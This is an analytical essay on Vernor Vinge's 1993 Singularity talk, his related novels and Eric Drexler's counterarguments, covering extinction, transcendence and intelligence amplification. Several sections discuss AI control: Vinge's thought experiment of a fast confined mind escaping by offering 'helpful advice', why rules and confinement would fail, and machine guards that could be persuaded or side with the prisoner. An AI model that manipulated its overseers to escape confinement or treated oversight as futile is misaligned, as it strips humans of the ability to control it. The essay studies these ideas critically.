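# Extinction and transcendence in Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity essay

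## Vernor Vinge and the Singularity, 1983 to 1993

The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term "Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which, he thought, older models of the future would stop working. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. One possible result was the physical extinction of biological humans. The best result he could imagine was transcendence, in which humans would become "their own successors" by turning into, or merging with, minds far greater than their own. He added that even this future, from one angle, looked a lot like his worst case.

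Vinge (1944–2024) grew up in Okemos, Michigan, and earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. At the time of the talk, according to a May 1993 biographical note in his *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993), he was an associate professor at San Diego State University. He had moved from pure mathematics to computer science in the mid-1970s, and his interests were distributed operating systems and computer architecture. He had also been selling science fiction since 1965 and had published five novels, the latest of which was about to share the Hugo Award, the field's main prize. He gave up teaching in 2000 to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

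NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium's proceedings, describes a meeting at the Lewis Research Center on 30 and 31 March 1993, intended to encourage thinking across disciplines about the science needed to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years". The four keynote speakers were Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and the computer artist Myron Krueger. Vinge's message to people planning for a millennium was that their planning horizon was closer to thirty years. He admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable looking at the events he predicted from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty.

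### What the essay claims

Vinge began with a comparison. The world stood on the edge of a change as large as the rise of human life on Earth, and the cause would be the creation of minds greater than human ones. A superhuman intelligence, in this sense, is any mind that exceeds every human mind, whatever its origin. He listed four routes to one:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
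2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that the person can reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the awake computer leaves people wholly outside the new mind. An awakened network includes people among its parts, and a person with a good enough interface or an improved brain is the new mind. The list therefore allows for two quite different fates, since the beings that overtake humanity may or may not have once been human.

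Vinge used the term intelligence amplification, or IA, for raising human ability through computers, networks and eventually direct links to the brain, as opposed to building a separate machine mind. He thought IA was already happening, though the people developing it mostly did not recognise it. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test. He also thought IA would be easier to achieve than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in the human brain, whereas the builders of a machine mind must first work out what a mind is and then construct all of it.

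Vinge argued for a sudden break by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection has to try everything out in the world itself. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations at much higher speeds would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Progress would speed up once these minds drove it, and there is no obvious reason it would not include designing still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. Three of his four routes depend largely on computer hardware, and he based his predicted date, between 2005 and 2030, mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

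Vinge called the period after the Singularity the Post-Human era, when humans are no longer the leading intelligence. He offered only analogies for what it would be like a day or a month in. The abstract's sentence about the end of the human era is therefore less definite than it sounds. That era could end because all humans die, because another intelligence takes the lead while they live on, or because humans themselves become the new leading intelligence. In the abstract's next sentences, Vinge asks whether such technological progress is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events so as to survive.

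Vinge credited earlier thinkers with versions of the idea. He quoted the mathematician Stan Ulam's report of a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. He himself considered the superhuman mind the essence of the Singularity, and thought technical progress without one would only produce a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed.

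### A rejection letter and a magazine column

Vinge had come to the idea of the Singularity through a practical difficulty in writing fiction. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay on his novels, traces this difficulty to his first attempt at a story, about a computer enhancing a human's intelligence. His younger sister persuaded him to use a chimpanzee instead, and "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. When he later tried to sell the version with the human, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with a note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can make up the thoughts of a chimpanzee, but not those of a mind more intelligent than the writer's own.

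For some years Vinge avoided the objection by writing about superhumans with recognisable ambitions. In *Grimm's World* (1969) and the novella *True Names* (1981), characters with unusual or amplified intelligence conquer their worlds or threaten to. This changed in January 1983 with a 711-word column for the magazine *Omni*. Vinge lists the column in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". It is also the earliest use of the word in this sense recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, although Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had first used it on a scientific panel in 1982.

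The column describes the coming of greater intelligences as a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which the world will pass "far beyond our understanding". Vinge here extends Campbell's objection from one character to the whole of history. He also complained that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that for a story set more than a century ahead "one needs a nuclear war in between".

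It is a joke about plotting, but it connects catastrophe with the Singularity ten years before the NASA talk. In the column, a war prevents the Singularity, or at least delays it long enough that readers can still recognise the world, but by 1993 physical extinction has become something the Singularity might cause. Vinge's next novel, *The Peace War* (1984), roughly follows the column's formula. It is a post-holocaust story in which a world government, the Peace Authority, suppresses technology by force.

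### The empty Earth of *Marooned in Realtime*

In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters bypass the Singularity inside "bobbles", mirrored spheres that nothing can penetrate and in which time stops. A person can spend a century or a million years in a bobble without ageing and then step out, but cannot return to the past.

People enter bobbles for different reasons. A criminal traps the policeman Wil Brierson in one. *Put government in a museum* (Varga, 1987), a review for a libertarian newsletter, describes how the president of New Mexico, the last government on Earth, tires of presiding over a tourist attraction and jumps five hundred years ahead with his followers. Everyone whose bobble opens after a certain date in the twenty-third century finds nobody there. A couple with advanced equipment, Yelén and Marta Korolev, spend fifty million years collecting the stragglers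 into one settlement. Then somebody arranges for Marta to be outside when the rest of the settlement jumps forward, and she grows old and dies alone. Brierson has to find her killer, and as he questions the suspects he hears what each thinks happened to the human race.

The settlers call that event the Extinction. They have very little evidence of what happened, because every survivor was inside a bobble at the time and nobody witnessed it. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* recounts that travellers had found the cities abandoned and in ruins. By the time of the settlement, even the ruins have gone. Raulerson (2013), in the introduction to *Singularities*, a study of science fiction and technoculture, lists the theories as alien invasion, ecological crisis, nuclear war and a passage to a higher order of existence.

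The best evidence for an invasion comes from Della Lu, a former Peace Authority agent who has spent most of nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone. She reports that intelligent life is extremely rare, and that the two other civilisations whose remains she found had vanished much as humanity did. An exterminator travelling from star to star would explain this pattern, but so would a general tendency of civilisations to turn into something else and leave. Lu has no proof of what caused either disappearance.

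One reason to suspect war is that, towards the end, private individuals owned arsenals larger than those of whole twentieth-century countries. The evidence for ecological collapse is weaker, and consists mainly of the planet being empty after centuries of industrial growth. The flourishing new animals that the settlers see don't count against it, because fifty million years is enough time for life to recover from almost anything. Raulerson says that both theories are dismissed in the course of the novel, and mocks the dismissal a little, attributing it to Vinge's faith that people are too resourceful to be permanently undone by a mere nuclear exchange. Varga had noticed something similar when the book was new. Vinge wanted to explore what several centuries of exponential growth would do to humanity, so he had to assume that people would not blow themselves up first and would learn to limit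 pollution. War and ecological collapse are rejected at least partly because the novel's premise requires humanity to have avoided them.

The remaining possibility is that humanity passed to something higher. Lu and Tunc Blumenthal, another space traveller, argue for this view, and Raulerson quotes the central speech at length. The speaker says that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years. People who extrapolated the curves got results that seemed absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the moon, but they came true. By 2200 people could increase human intelligence itself, on which all other progress rests. The speaker guesses that by the middle of that century they could achieve any goal that could be stated without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals and striving, but unimproved people could not understand them. The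 speaker therefore thinks it is absurd to call that time the Extinction, and calls it a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down" and different models are needed.

The settlers can see how quickly technology advanced by comparing their own equipment. Those who entered their bobbles late have far better machines than those who entered early, and even among the best equipped, a small difference in departure date makes a large difference in power. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* describes a group of slightly enhanced humans who worked out, in the early twenty-third century, how to distil antimatter directly from the sun. Two years later, a slightly more enhanced group found the project boring. Such a rapid change in interests makes it easier to believe that a whole population lost interest in Earth.

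Still, the speech does not fully support the claim in its last line. A civilisation that can achieve any goal can leave the planet, but it can also kill itself, by design or by mistake, and a single faction with such powers might be enough to do it. The breakdown of extrapolation reflects the limits of the people extrapolating and does not show whether anyone survived. The remark about continued goals and striving does imply survivors of some sort, but the speaker is projecting a trend, and no one in the settlement saw where it led.

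### How firmly the novel takes a side

Many readers have treated the question as settled. In *Murder in deep time* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton writes that everyone outside a bobble "suddenly disappeared in a Singularity", without mentioning any dispute. The SF Encyclopedia entry describes Earth as an abandoned playground that "an evolving humanity" left behind long ago. Raulerson goes furthest and presents the answer as reached by elimination: humans could not have died off, so "logically" they must have transcended.

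*Vinge's Road to the Singularity* more cautiously suggests that Vinge favours the account given by Lu and Blumenthal, though he never says so. This fits the speech better than Raulerson's "logically" does. The speaker calls a central step a guess and ends by saying that the right models are beyond human intelligence, which would be a strange way to end a proof by elimination. An invasion would also explain Lu's two dead civilisations as well as a Singularity would, and the story never gives evidence to show which was responsible.

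Vinge almost certainly leaned towards transcendence. Varga reports that in an afterword Vinge predicted a real-world singularity, a metamorphosis of the human animal that people then living might see, and wondered whether the same change in other species explains why we don't hear from them. In the story, the Korolevs' long-term plan is to rebuild civilisation until it can have its own Singularity, which would be insane if they believed the last one had killed everybody. Their more immediate worry is extinction. They calculate that they have barely enough genetic diversity to keep the species going. A saboteur has damaged the equipment and the bank of fertilised eggs they meant to use to repopulate the planet, and the fight that ends the murder case kills about half of the people left.

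The people who come out of the bobbles in Vinge's story find the same empty planet whether humanity has died or become something wonderful. They can argue about which word to use, and the word matters a good deal to them, but their grief for lost families does not depend on it, since someone like Brierson has lost his wife and children either way.

### Helpers and a destroyer in *A Fire Upon the Deep*

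*Go read some Vernor Vinge*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, observes that the bobble novels solve the Singularity problem by splitting the world up in time, while other books of Vinge's split it up in space. *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published in April 1992, eleven months before the NASA talk, is the first of the spatial novels. Its galaxy has four concentric zones with different physical laws. No intelligence can exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. The Slow Zone, which surrounds them and contains Earth, allows biological minds but not truly intelligent machines or faster-than-light travel. Farther out, in the Beyond, machines can think, ships can travel faster than light, and countless species trade and quarrel. A civilisation of the Beyond that reaches its own Singularity becomes a Power and moves to the outermost zone, the Transcend, and those it leaves behind can understand little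 of what it does afterwards.

With this arrangement, Vinge could put ordinary people and transcended minds in one story and describe the fate of the transcended, which he had previously had to leave out. As Strange Horizons explains, the Powers mostly ignore lesser beings, but occasionally one turns its attention back to the rest of the galaxy, and the malign ones are called Perversions.

The disaster in *A Fire Upon the Deep* begins with an attempt at transcendence. According to Publishers Weekly, a human colony experiments with ancient technology in the hope of finding a path to the Transcend, but instead releases an evil power known as the Blight, which spreads through the Beyond. The SF Encyclopedia entry first describes it as destroying civilisations, then corrects this to absorbing them. The Blight takes over populations and uses them as instruments, so its victims stay alive but no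 longer control their bodies. The heroes learn that it can subvert every member of the species to which two of their crew belong.

The helpers are the same kind of entity as the Blight. Two self-aware entities that arise in the same laboratory, by much the same process as the Blight, plot to save the humans there before the Blight reaches full strength. A Power called Old One rebuilds a dead human, Pham Nuwen, as its agent, and gives him the knowledge he will need while the Blight is killing it. A weapon called the Countermeasure, smuggled out of the laboratory on a refugee ship, finally stops the Blight. The same experiment produced both the saviour and the destroyer, so nothing in the colonists' procedure distinguished between them.

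Help from above is also destructive. In EBSCO's plot summary, the galaxy is saved, although a piece of high civilisation "has been set back for some period of time". This understates the damage. The Countermeasure pushes the Slow Zone outwards across thousands of light years, killing the Blight, which needs the physics of the outer galaxy to think. Thousands of civilisations that depended on the same physics collapse, and trillions of people die with them. The surviving humans end up on a medieval planet deep inside the enlarged Slow Zone, safe from the Blight but cut off from the Transcend.

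## 1993: the argument that humanity could be destroyed or put to use

In his novels, Vinge could start a disaster by giving a laboratory bad luck. In the NASA talk he had to argue that people could not simply decline to build superhuman minds, or build them and keep them locked up. Vinge does this in a few paragraphs under the heading "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", and his steps are roughly these:

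1. If technology can produce superhuman intelligence, somebody will produce it, because every advance in that direction gives its owner an edge over competitors.
2. Physical confinement would not hold a superhuman intelligence for long.
3. Engineers could build rules of conduct into such a mind, but rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would favour the unrestricted kind.
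4. People can therefore neither prevent the Singularity nor confine it, and have to ask how bad the Post-Human era could be.

The argument ends in a question. Someone who accepts every step has reason to think that humans will lose control, but not yet that the new minds will hurt them. Vinge discusses that possible harm separately and much more briefly.

### Why a ban would fail

Vinge does not claim to know that superhuman machines are possible. He mentions the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against machine minds, and a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. A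 few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. In that case there might never be a Singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably regard the result as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

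Vinge is certain that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, he argues, the work would go on. He thinks a real law like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, which forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind, would only guarantee that someone else got the machine first, because the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are too great to pass up.

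This explains why one country's law would fail. It doesn't explain why governments that were all afraid could not enforce a ban together. An engineer whom Vinge cites, Eric Drexler, had already worked through that case in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology. By this Drexler meant manufacture with "assemblers", tiny machines that put things together molecule by molecule. He thought the prospects of stopping nanotechnology and of stopping advanced AI were equally poor, and he gave reasons for each way of trying:

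- Individual researchers can refuse to take part, but others will carry on.
- A popular movement can win a national ban only where the public has power, so its greatest success would be to hand the lead to a more repressive state.
- A worldwide treaty needs an agreed place to stop. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with its own medical, military and economic benefits, and no inspector could be sure that a hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough.
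- A ban by force would require one power to conquer rivals that have nuclear weapons, and then to watch the whole world, itself included, without ever relaxing.

Drexler makes the better case, since he shows why a shared ban would be so hard to verify. He also draws a more careful conclusion than Vinge, whose flat "it will" allows no exception. Drexler calls a worldwide ban "almost impossible", but accepts that universal policing on a totalitarian scale might stop independent work on assemblers indefinitely, though such policing would be roughly as bad as the danger itself.

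The argument from advantage also seems odd when applied to the last step. An army gains nothing from a machine it cannot control, and Vinge goes on to argue that nobody could control this one. Frightened governments would then have a selfish reason to stop just short of it, but they would have to know how close they were. Vinge expects the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, who will protest that all their earlier models were catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters. Events since 1993 have tested his claim, which is most convincing when read as a claim about a long run of profitable improvements in which nobody recognises the last one in time.

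### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

I. J. Good had written that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He took Drexler to be proposing the same machine with some added caution, confined by rules or physical barriers so that people could examine its results and use them safely.

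Vinge argued against the barriers with a thought experiment in which you are shut in a house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of thought for you would take about 32 seconds of their time.

| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
| --- | --- |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
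| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,000 years |

While a master spends a minute reading a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of subjective time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

The prisoner in this story gets free because its masters act on its advice without understanding the full consequences. They could stay safe by refusing all advice, but they built the mind to get its advice. This is presumably why Vinge calls confinement "intrinsically impractical" rather than merely difficult. Stronger confinement would not help, because the danger and the benefit both come from the advice.

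The prisoner's one serious handicap is that events outside the house do not speed up with the prisoner's thoughts. If the masters take an hour to fetch an answer, the prisoner waits more than a century for it. Tens of thousands of years spent thinking about a handful of facts might produce a brilliant plan or a mad one. Vinge partly concedes this when he says that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

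Vinge calls a mind that is human in quality but runs faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, not just faster. He asks whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight, and clearly thinks it would not. A weakly superhuman prisoner is therefore easier to confine, and if its masters can't hold it, they have little hope of holding a mind that understands things they never could.

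The dog example also creates a difficulty for Vinge. If no amount of time lets a dog reach a human insight, there may be cells that no human-level mind could escape by thinking, however long it had. His "little doubt" is reasonable for a house whose human masters read the prisoner's messages, since people have always been able to persuade other people, but it is less obviously reasonable for every cell an engineer might design.

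### Guards as fast as the prisoner

The best-known barrier in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's "sealed assembler lab", is designed to contain something much simpler. The lab is the size of a thumb, and its work space is no wider than a human hair. Sensors and shells of strong diamond composite surround this space, along with a charge that burns the contents if anyone or anything breaks through. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* restates the idea and explains that the small scale is an advantage, because a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person.

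Drexler designed this laboratory to let information out while keeping dangerous devices in. This suits simple replicators, machines that copy themselves, because they have no intelligence and nobody has designed them to escape. It would suit Vinge's prisoner poorly, because he uses information to get out. Drexler himself thought that containing replicators would be no great challenge, but that stopping people from stealing assemblers would be harder because the opponents would be intelligent.

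For AI systems he relied instead on having many of them. He compared a good AI system to a scientific community, where some members propose ideas and others weed out most of the bad ones by criticising them. A mind could have parts that reject actions on ethical grounds, much as a conscience does. An automated engineering system could be a kind of market in which many programs, most of them simple and specialised, sell services to one another, and it need not resemble a person. Different people would write the programs and run them on different machines, so no single group could easily seize the whole system. People would also use intelligent machines to check and balance one another, as the branches of a government do.

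Drexler used the same figure as Vinge to argue the opposite. He wrote that AI systems that think a million times faster than people "will have more time for second thoughts", and he concluded that people could probably make them trustworthy, at least by human standards.

This is a real answer to the thought experiment, because the prisoner's whole advantage is speed, and a guard that is also a machine can read each message as fast as the prisoner writes it. But the people who have to choose the guards are slow. If the guards can be bribed or persuaded, or simply have more in common with the prisoner than with the masters, the masters are no better off than before. Vinge doesn't discuss guards of this kind. Drexler's examples of successful defence, such as immune systems and courts, mostly involve attackers and defenders that are about equally matched. They are less reassuring about a strongly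 superhuman mind, because people would find its equals just as hard to judge.

Drexler's plan also needs time. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough to proceed cautiously, and to use it to build "active shields", automated defences that would act somewhat like white blood cells against hostile replicators. He calculated that an engineering system a million times faster than a human engineer could do a million years of design work in one year. But he warned that with advanced AI, falling a single day behind could be fatal, and that people who feared losing the race might panic. His hopes therefore depend on how hard the competitors who are behind try to catch up, and Vinge expected intense competition.

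### Rules that cost ability

Vinge's example of built-in rules is Asimov's Laws, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his robots. In order of priority, they require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself. Vinge's objection to such rules is economic. A machine bound tightly enough to be safe would be "clearly inferior" to an unbound one, so human competition would favour developing the more dangerous models. He doesn't argue, as many critics have, that a clever machine would find loopholes in the laws.

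He gives no example, and the claim is less obvious than it looks. Brakes make a car more useful, since nobody would drive fast without them, and the buyer of a powerful machine has good reason to want one that won't ruin its owner. Drexler's picture of AI supports this, because the internal critics that make a system safer also stop it from acting on bad ideas. But Drexler agreed that some restrictions are crippling. A flexible AI has to form hypotheses, vary them and throw out the failures, and removing any of these abilities would make it "stupid, stubborn, or insane". The two men differ over which sort of restriction safety would require. Vinge is probably right that safety would make a machine less capable if it requires fixed limits on what the machine may do, but he may be wrong if good judgement is enough.

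The claim also depends on the earlier one about competition. If governments could somehow enforce a common standard, a restricted machine would have no unrestricted rivals to lose to. The confinement argument depends less on competition, since a laboratory with no competitors would still face the confined machine's helpful advice.

Vinge is sorry to give up the Asimov dream, which he calls wonderful. He imagines a willing slave, a thousand times as capable as its owner, that could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live among benevolent gods in a universe they never really understood. He adds that one of his own wishes might be to become one of those gods.

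### One sentence on extinction

Vinge asks how bad the Post-Human era could be if people can neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, and answers "pretty bad". His next sentence, "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", is the only one he gives to the idea in his own voice. The wording is the same in the proceedings that NASA published in 1993, so later editing did not shorten it.

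Vinge gave dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and guessed at the speed of a data link into the optic nerve, but he put no probability on extinction and didn't even call it likely or unlikely. He also gave no mechanism, so his listeners could not tell whether he had in mind a war, a plague, or machines that use up what people need to live. Nor did he give the new minds a motive for destroying humanity. The confinement argument doesn't supply one, because a mind that wants to escape may not want to harm the people who confined it. Elsewhere in the essay he even suggests that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than an amplified human, whose mind still has a core "based on fang and talon".

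Vinge claims only that extinction is possible, which requires few assumptions. If beings far more powerful than humans are beyond human control, human survival depends on what those beings do, and it would be rash to rule out extinction. The argument gives no way to estimate whether the chance is one in two or one in a million.

In the next sentence, Vinge does begin to suggest a cause. He reports, in brackets, Drexler's remark that, given everything nanotechnology can do, perhaps governments would simply decide that they no longer need citizens. In this version, people do away with other people. Governments have always needed their subjects as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which has given even cruel rulers a reason to keep most of them alive. Machines that could do all the work would remove that reason. Drexler took the danger seriously, and warned that an aggressive state with AI and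 nanotechnology could "seize and rule (or exterminate)" even a nation of Gandhis.

A few pages before Drexler's remark, Vinge wrote that he expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs, until a small and shrinking elite did all the truly productive work and the old predictions of technological unemployment finally came true. This forecast fits the remark well, but Vinge does not connect the two, and he delivers the remark with an exclamation mark, like a grim joke. A government that no longer needs its citizens might also just pay them to stay at home. Still, the remark is the closest Vinge comes to saying why anyone would want humanity gone, and it doesn't require a superhuman mind with wishes of its own.

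### Human-level minds as spare parts

Vinge then says that physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility, and asks his listeners to think of the different ways humans relate to animals. He calls some of the crude physical abuses implausible, but trails off with "yet....". Presumably he means that a superhuman mind would have little use for human meat or hides. But people also use animals for their abilities, such as a dog's ability to guard a house or follow a scent, and Vinge thought there would be plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability in a Post-Human world.

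Vinge suggests that minds about as capable as a person's might run as embedded systems in autonomous devices, or as self-aware "daemons" in the lower functioning of larger minds. In computing, a daemon is a program that works in the background without its user noticing. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, whose 1985 book of that name describes a mind as a collection of many simpler processes. Minsky's processes are too simple to have minds of their own, whereas some components of the larger mind Vinge imagines would be self-aware and about as capable as a person.

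Some of these components might do nothing but digital signal processing, and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided "*dedication*" that would put them in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none would be flesh-and-blood humans, but they might be the closest thing left to what people now call human.

This future could include human extinction, because the human-level components could still be at work after every biological human had died. Vinge does not say where the components would come from. Engineers might have copied them from human brains and removed whatever the job did not require, or designed them from scratch. Copying and stripping down a mind would be a terrible thing to do to a person, but designing a new one is harder to judge, because a mind built to love signal processing might be perfectly content with it.

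Vinge doesn't explain why he finds this more frightening than extinction. He dwells on the creatures' dedication and says nothing about pain, so his reason may not be that death ends suffering while a useful component can go on working for as long as there is work. Unlike the Blight's victims in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, who are used against their will, the creatures in the essay have no will left to resist with. They exist because there are jobs for them to fill, so nobody has to be evil to create them. Perhaps he was disturbed that something recognisably human would survive, but without most of what makes a human life worth having, because the work didn't require it.

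As a forecast, the argument depends on Vinge's doubtful assumption that the new minds would want "human equivalent" parts. A strongly superhuman engineer might well find it more efficient to process signals with machinery that is not aware of anything, as engineers already did in 1993. Drexler's market of programs designs things better than any human team can, yet most of those programs are simple and specialized. If powerful minds are built this way, there may be very few places for a human-level component.

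The comparison with animals is also a weak guide to humanity's fate. Humans farm some species, keep others as pets, protect a few at great expense, and have wiped out many without meaning to. This record could support almost any prediction, including kind ones, and Vinge backed away from the analogy in 1996. In the 1993 essay, he uses it to widen the range of bad outcomes without trying to say which is most likely.

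### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

In the middle of the passage, Vinge brings up a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered as I. J. Good's. In Vinge's paraphrase, it applies the Golden Rule to beings of unequal power: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

Vinge attributed the rule to Good from memory alone. He begins his note on it by asking for help, because he clearly recalled hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s but could not find where Good had said it. People on the internet had pointed him to related work by G. Harry Stine and Andrew Haley on "metalaw", a proposed set of principles for dealings with extraterrestrials. The one article he lists is Stine's "How to Get along with Extraterrestrials ... or Your Neighbor", which appeared in *Analog* in February 1980, a decade or more too late to be what he had heard. He offers it only as a related item.

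Vinge calls the rule wonderful and paradoxical, says that most of his friends don't believe it, and admits that its "game-theoretic payoff" is hard to articulate. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, offers an explanation for why selfish players might be kind to one another. If they expect to meet again, each can reward kindness and punish cruelty, so both benefit from being kind. This explanation fails when one side is too weak to reward or punish the other, as a rabbit is with a human and as a human might be with a superhuman mind.

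The trouble is easier to see with three levels. Suppose that humans are kind to animals and hope that superhuman minds will be kind to humans in turn. Humans give something up to benefit the animals, but the superhuman minds get nothing, so they have no selfish reason to reward the humans. They might have one if they suspected that something still greater was watching how they treated the beings below them. But the same problem would then arise for that greater being, and a mind that felt sure it was at the top would have no reason to follow the rule.

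Vinge suggests, more modestly, that if humans could follow the rule, it might indicate something about the plausibility of such kindness "in this universe". On this reading, treating animals well would be evidence that a powerful mind can be kind to a weaker one when it has nothing to gain, but it would not cause anyone to treat humans well. The evidence has to come from actual behaviour, and the human record with animals is not encouraging. Vinge remarks that the advice may be moot at this late date.

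Directly after this passage, Vinge repeats that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but adds that humans will be the ones who start it. Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, he says, and people are free to set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. This does not fit easily with his argument about rules, in which competition leads people to build the dangerous machine whatever anyone would prefer. If people have any freedom left, it must be to choose among routes that are all competitive. He hoped intelligence amplification would be a safer one, because it would let people take part in the transcendence themselves.

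## 1993: the best outcome Vinge could imagine

When people amplify their own minds, no slower mind has to keep a faster one locked up, because the mind that becomes powerful is the one that was already giving the orders. This is presumably what Vinge meant when he wrote that IA "allows our participation in a kind of transcendance", and it explains why he had hoped that IA would lead to the Singularity more safely than a machine mind would.

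### Building on people

Vinge also expected IA to be easier, since it starts from a brain that already works. An amplifier can be useful even if it does only one thing well, because the person does the rest. In notes written in 2003 and included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he reports that Good's 1965 paper had already suggested human-machine symbiosis as a possible step towards the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed chess teams of humans and machines.

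In 1993 Vinge offered two theories about the history of life as "conjectural precedent". The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on crystal growth. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that the great driving force in evolution is mutualism, in which different organisms live together and both benefit. In each theory, something new and more capable begins by attaching itself to something old.

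These precedents are less comforting than they look. If Cairns-Smith was right, biological life eventually stopped depending on crystals, and nobody has found a living crystal organism. Margulis's best-known example is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy and descends from bacteria that once lived independently. Mitochondria survive in enormous numbers, but only as components of something larger. The older partner goes extinct in the first case and is used as a component in the second, and Vinge had described both fates a few pages earlier as the dangers of the Post-Human era.

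Most of the projects he proposed were far more modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, an idea that later had mixed results. He wanted programs for difficult search problems to have displays that let a person use intuition to guide the machine, and decision-support systems in which the user and the program advised each other. Office networks could make a group of colleagues into a "combination organism" more effective than any of its members. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else on his list did.

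Other projects involved connecting computers to the nervous system. Engineers could already make devices that passed signals between nerves and silicon, which would be useful in artificial limbs. Vinge thought that even a link of 100 bits per second into the brain would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely, and adding a channel without taking over an existing one would be harder still. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

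Vinge did not want anyone to cut funding for AI, because he expected AI and intelligence amplification (IA) each to produce results the other could use. This limits how much IA could improve safety, even if IA itself were perfectly safe. People who promoted IA would not be replacing AI with a better route, and some of their discoveries would help engineers build machine minds.

### Why taking part did not make it safe

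After setting out these projects, Vinge admitted that he had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches among them. He was sure only that people should consider the proposals and that they might provide more options, and he found some of them frightening "on their face".

One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge doesn't develop the point, but his own argument about competition makes the concern more serious. If every advance gives its owner an edge, the first people to amplify themselves can use their new abilities to get the next amplifier before anyone else. People outside this group would have no more control over them than over a machine, and the "our" in "our participation" would refer to very few people. Vinge saw a similar danger in the office networks. He meant them for teams with a shared task, and warned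 that in politics the same automation would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

Amplified people would also keep their human instincts. Vinge thought that millions of years of evolution had made humans see competition as deadly, although much of this deadliness might no longer be necessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and are brought into their enterprises. Amplification would give the old instincts new power, so he suggested that a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

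Vinge's worry is reasonable, but the comparison is unfair to humans. Evolution also gave them affection for children, shame, and a dislike of seeing others suffer, and a machine built from scratch would have none of these unless somebody put them there. By Vinge's own account, its builders would be competing for economic and military advantage, and they might well build a machine to compete too. Vinge wrote only that a creature built from scratch "might possibly" be more benign.

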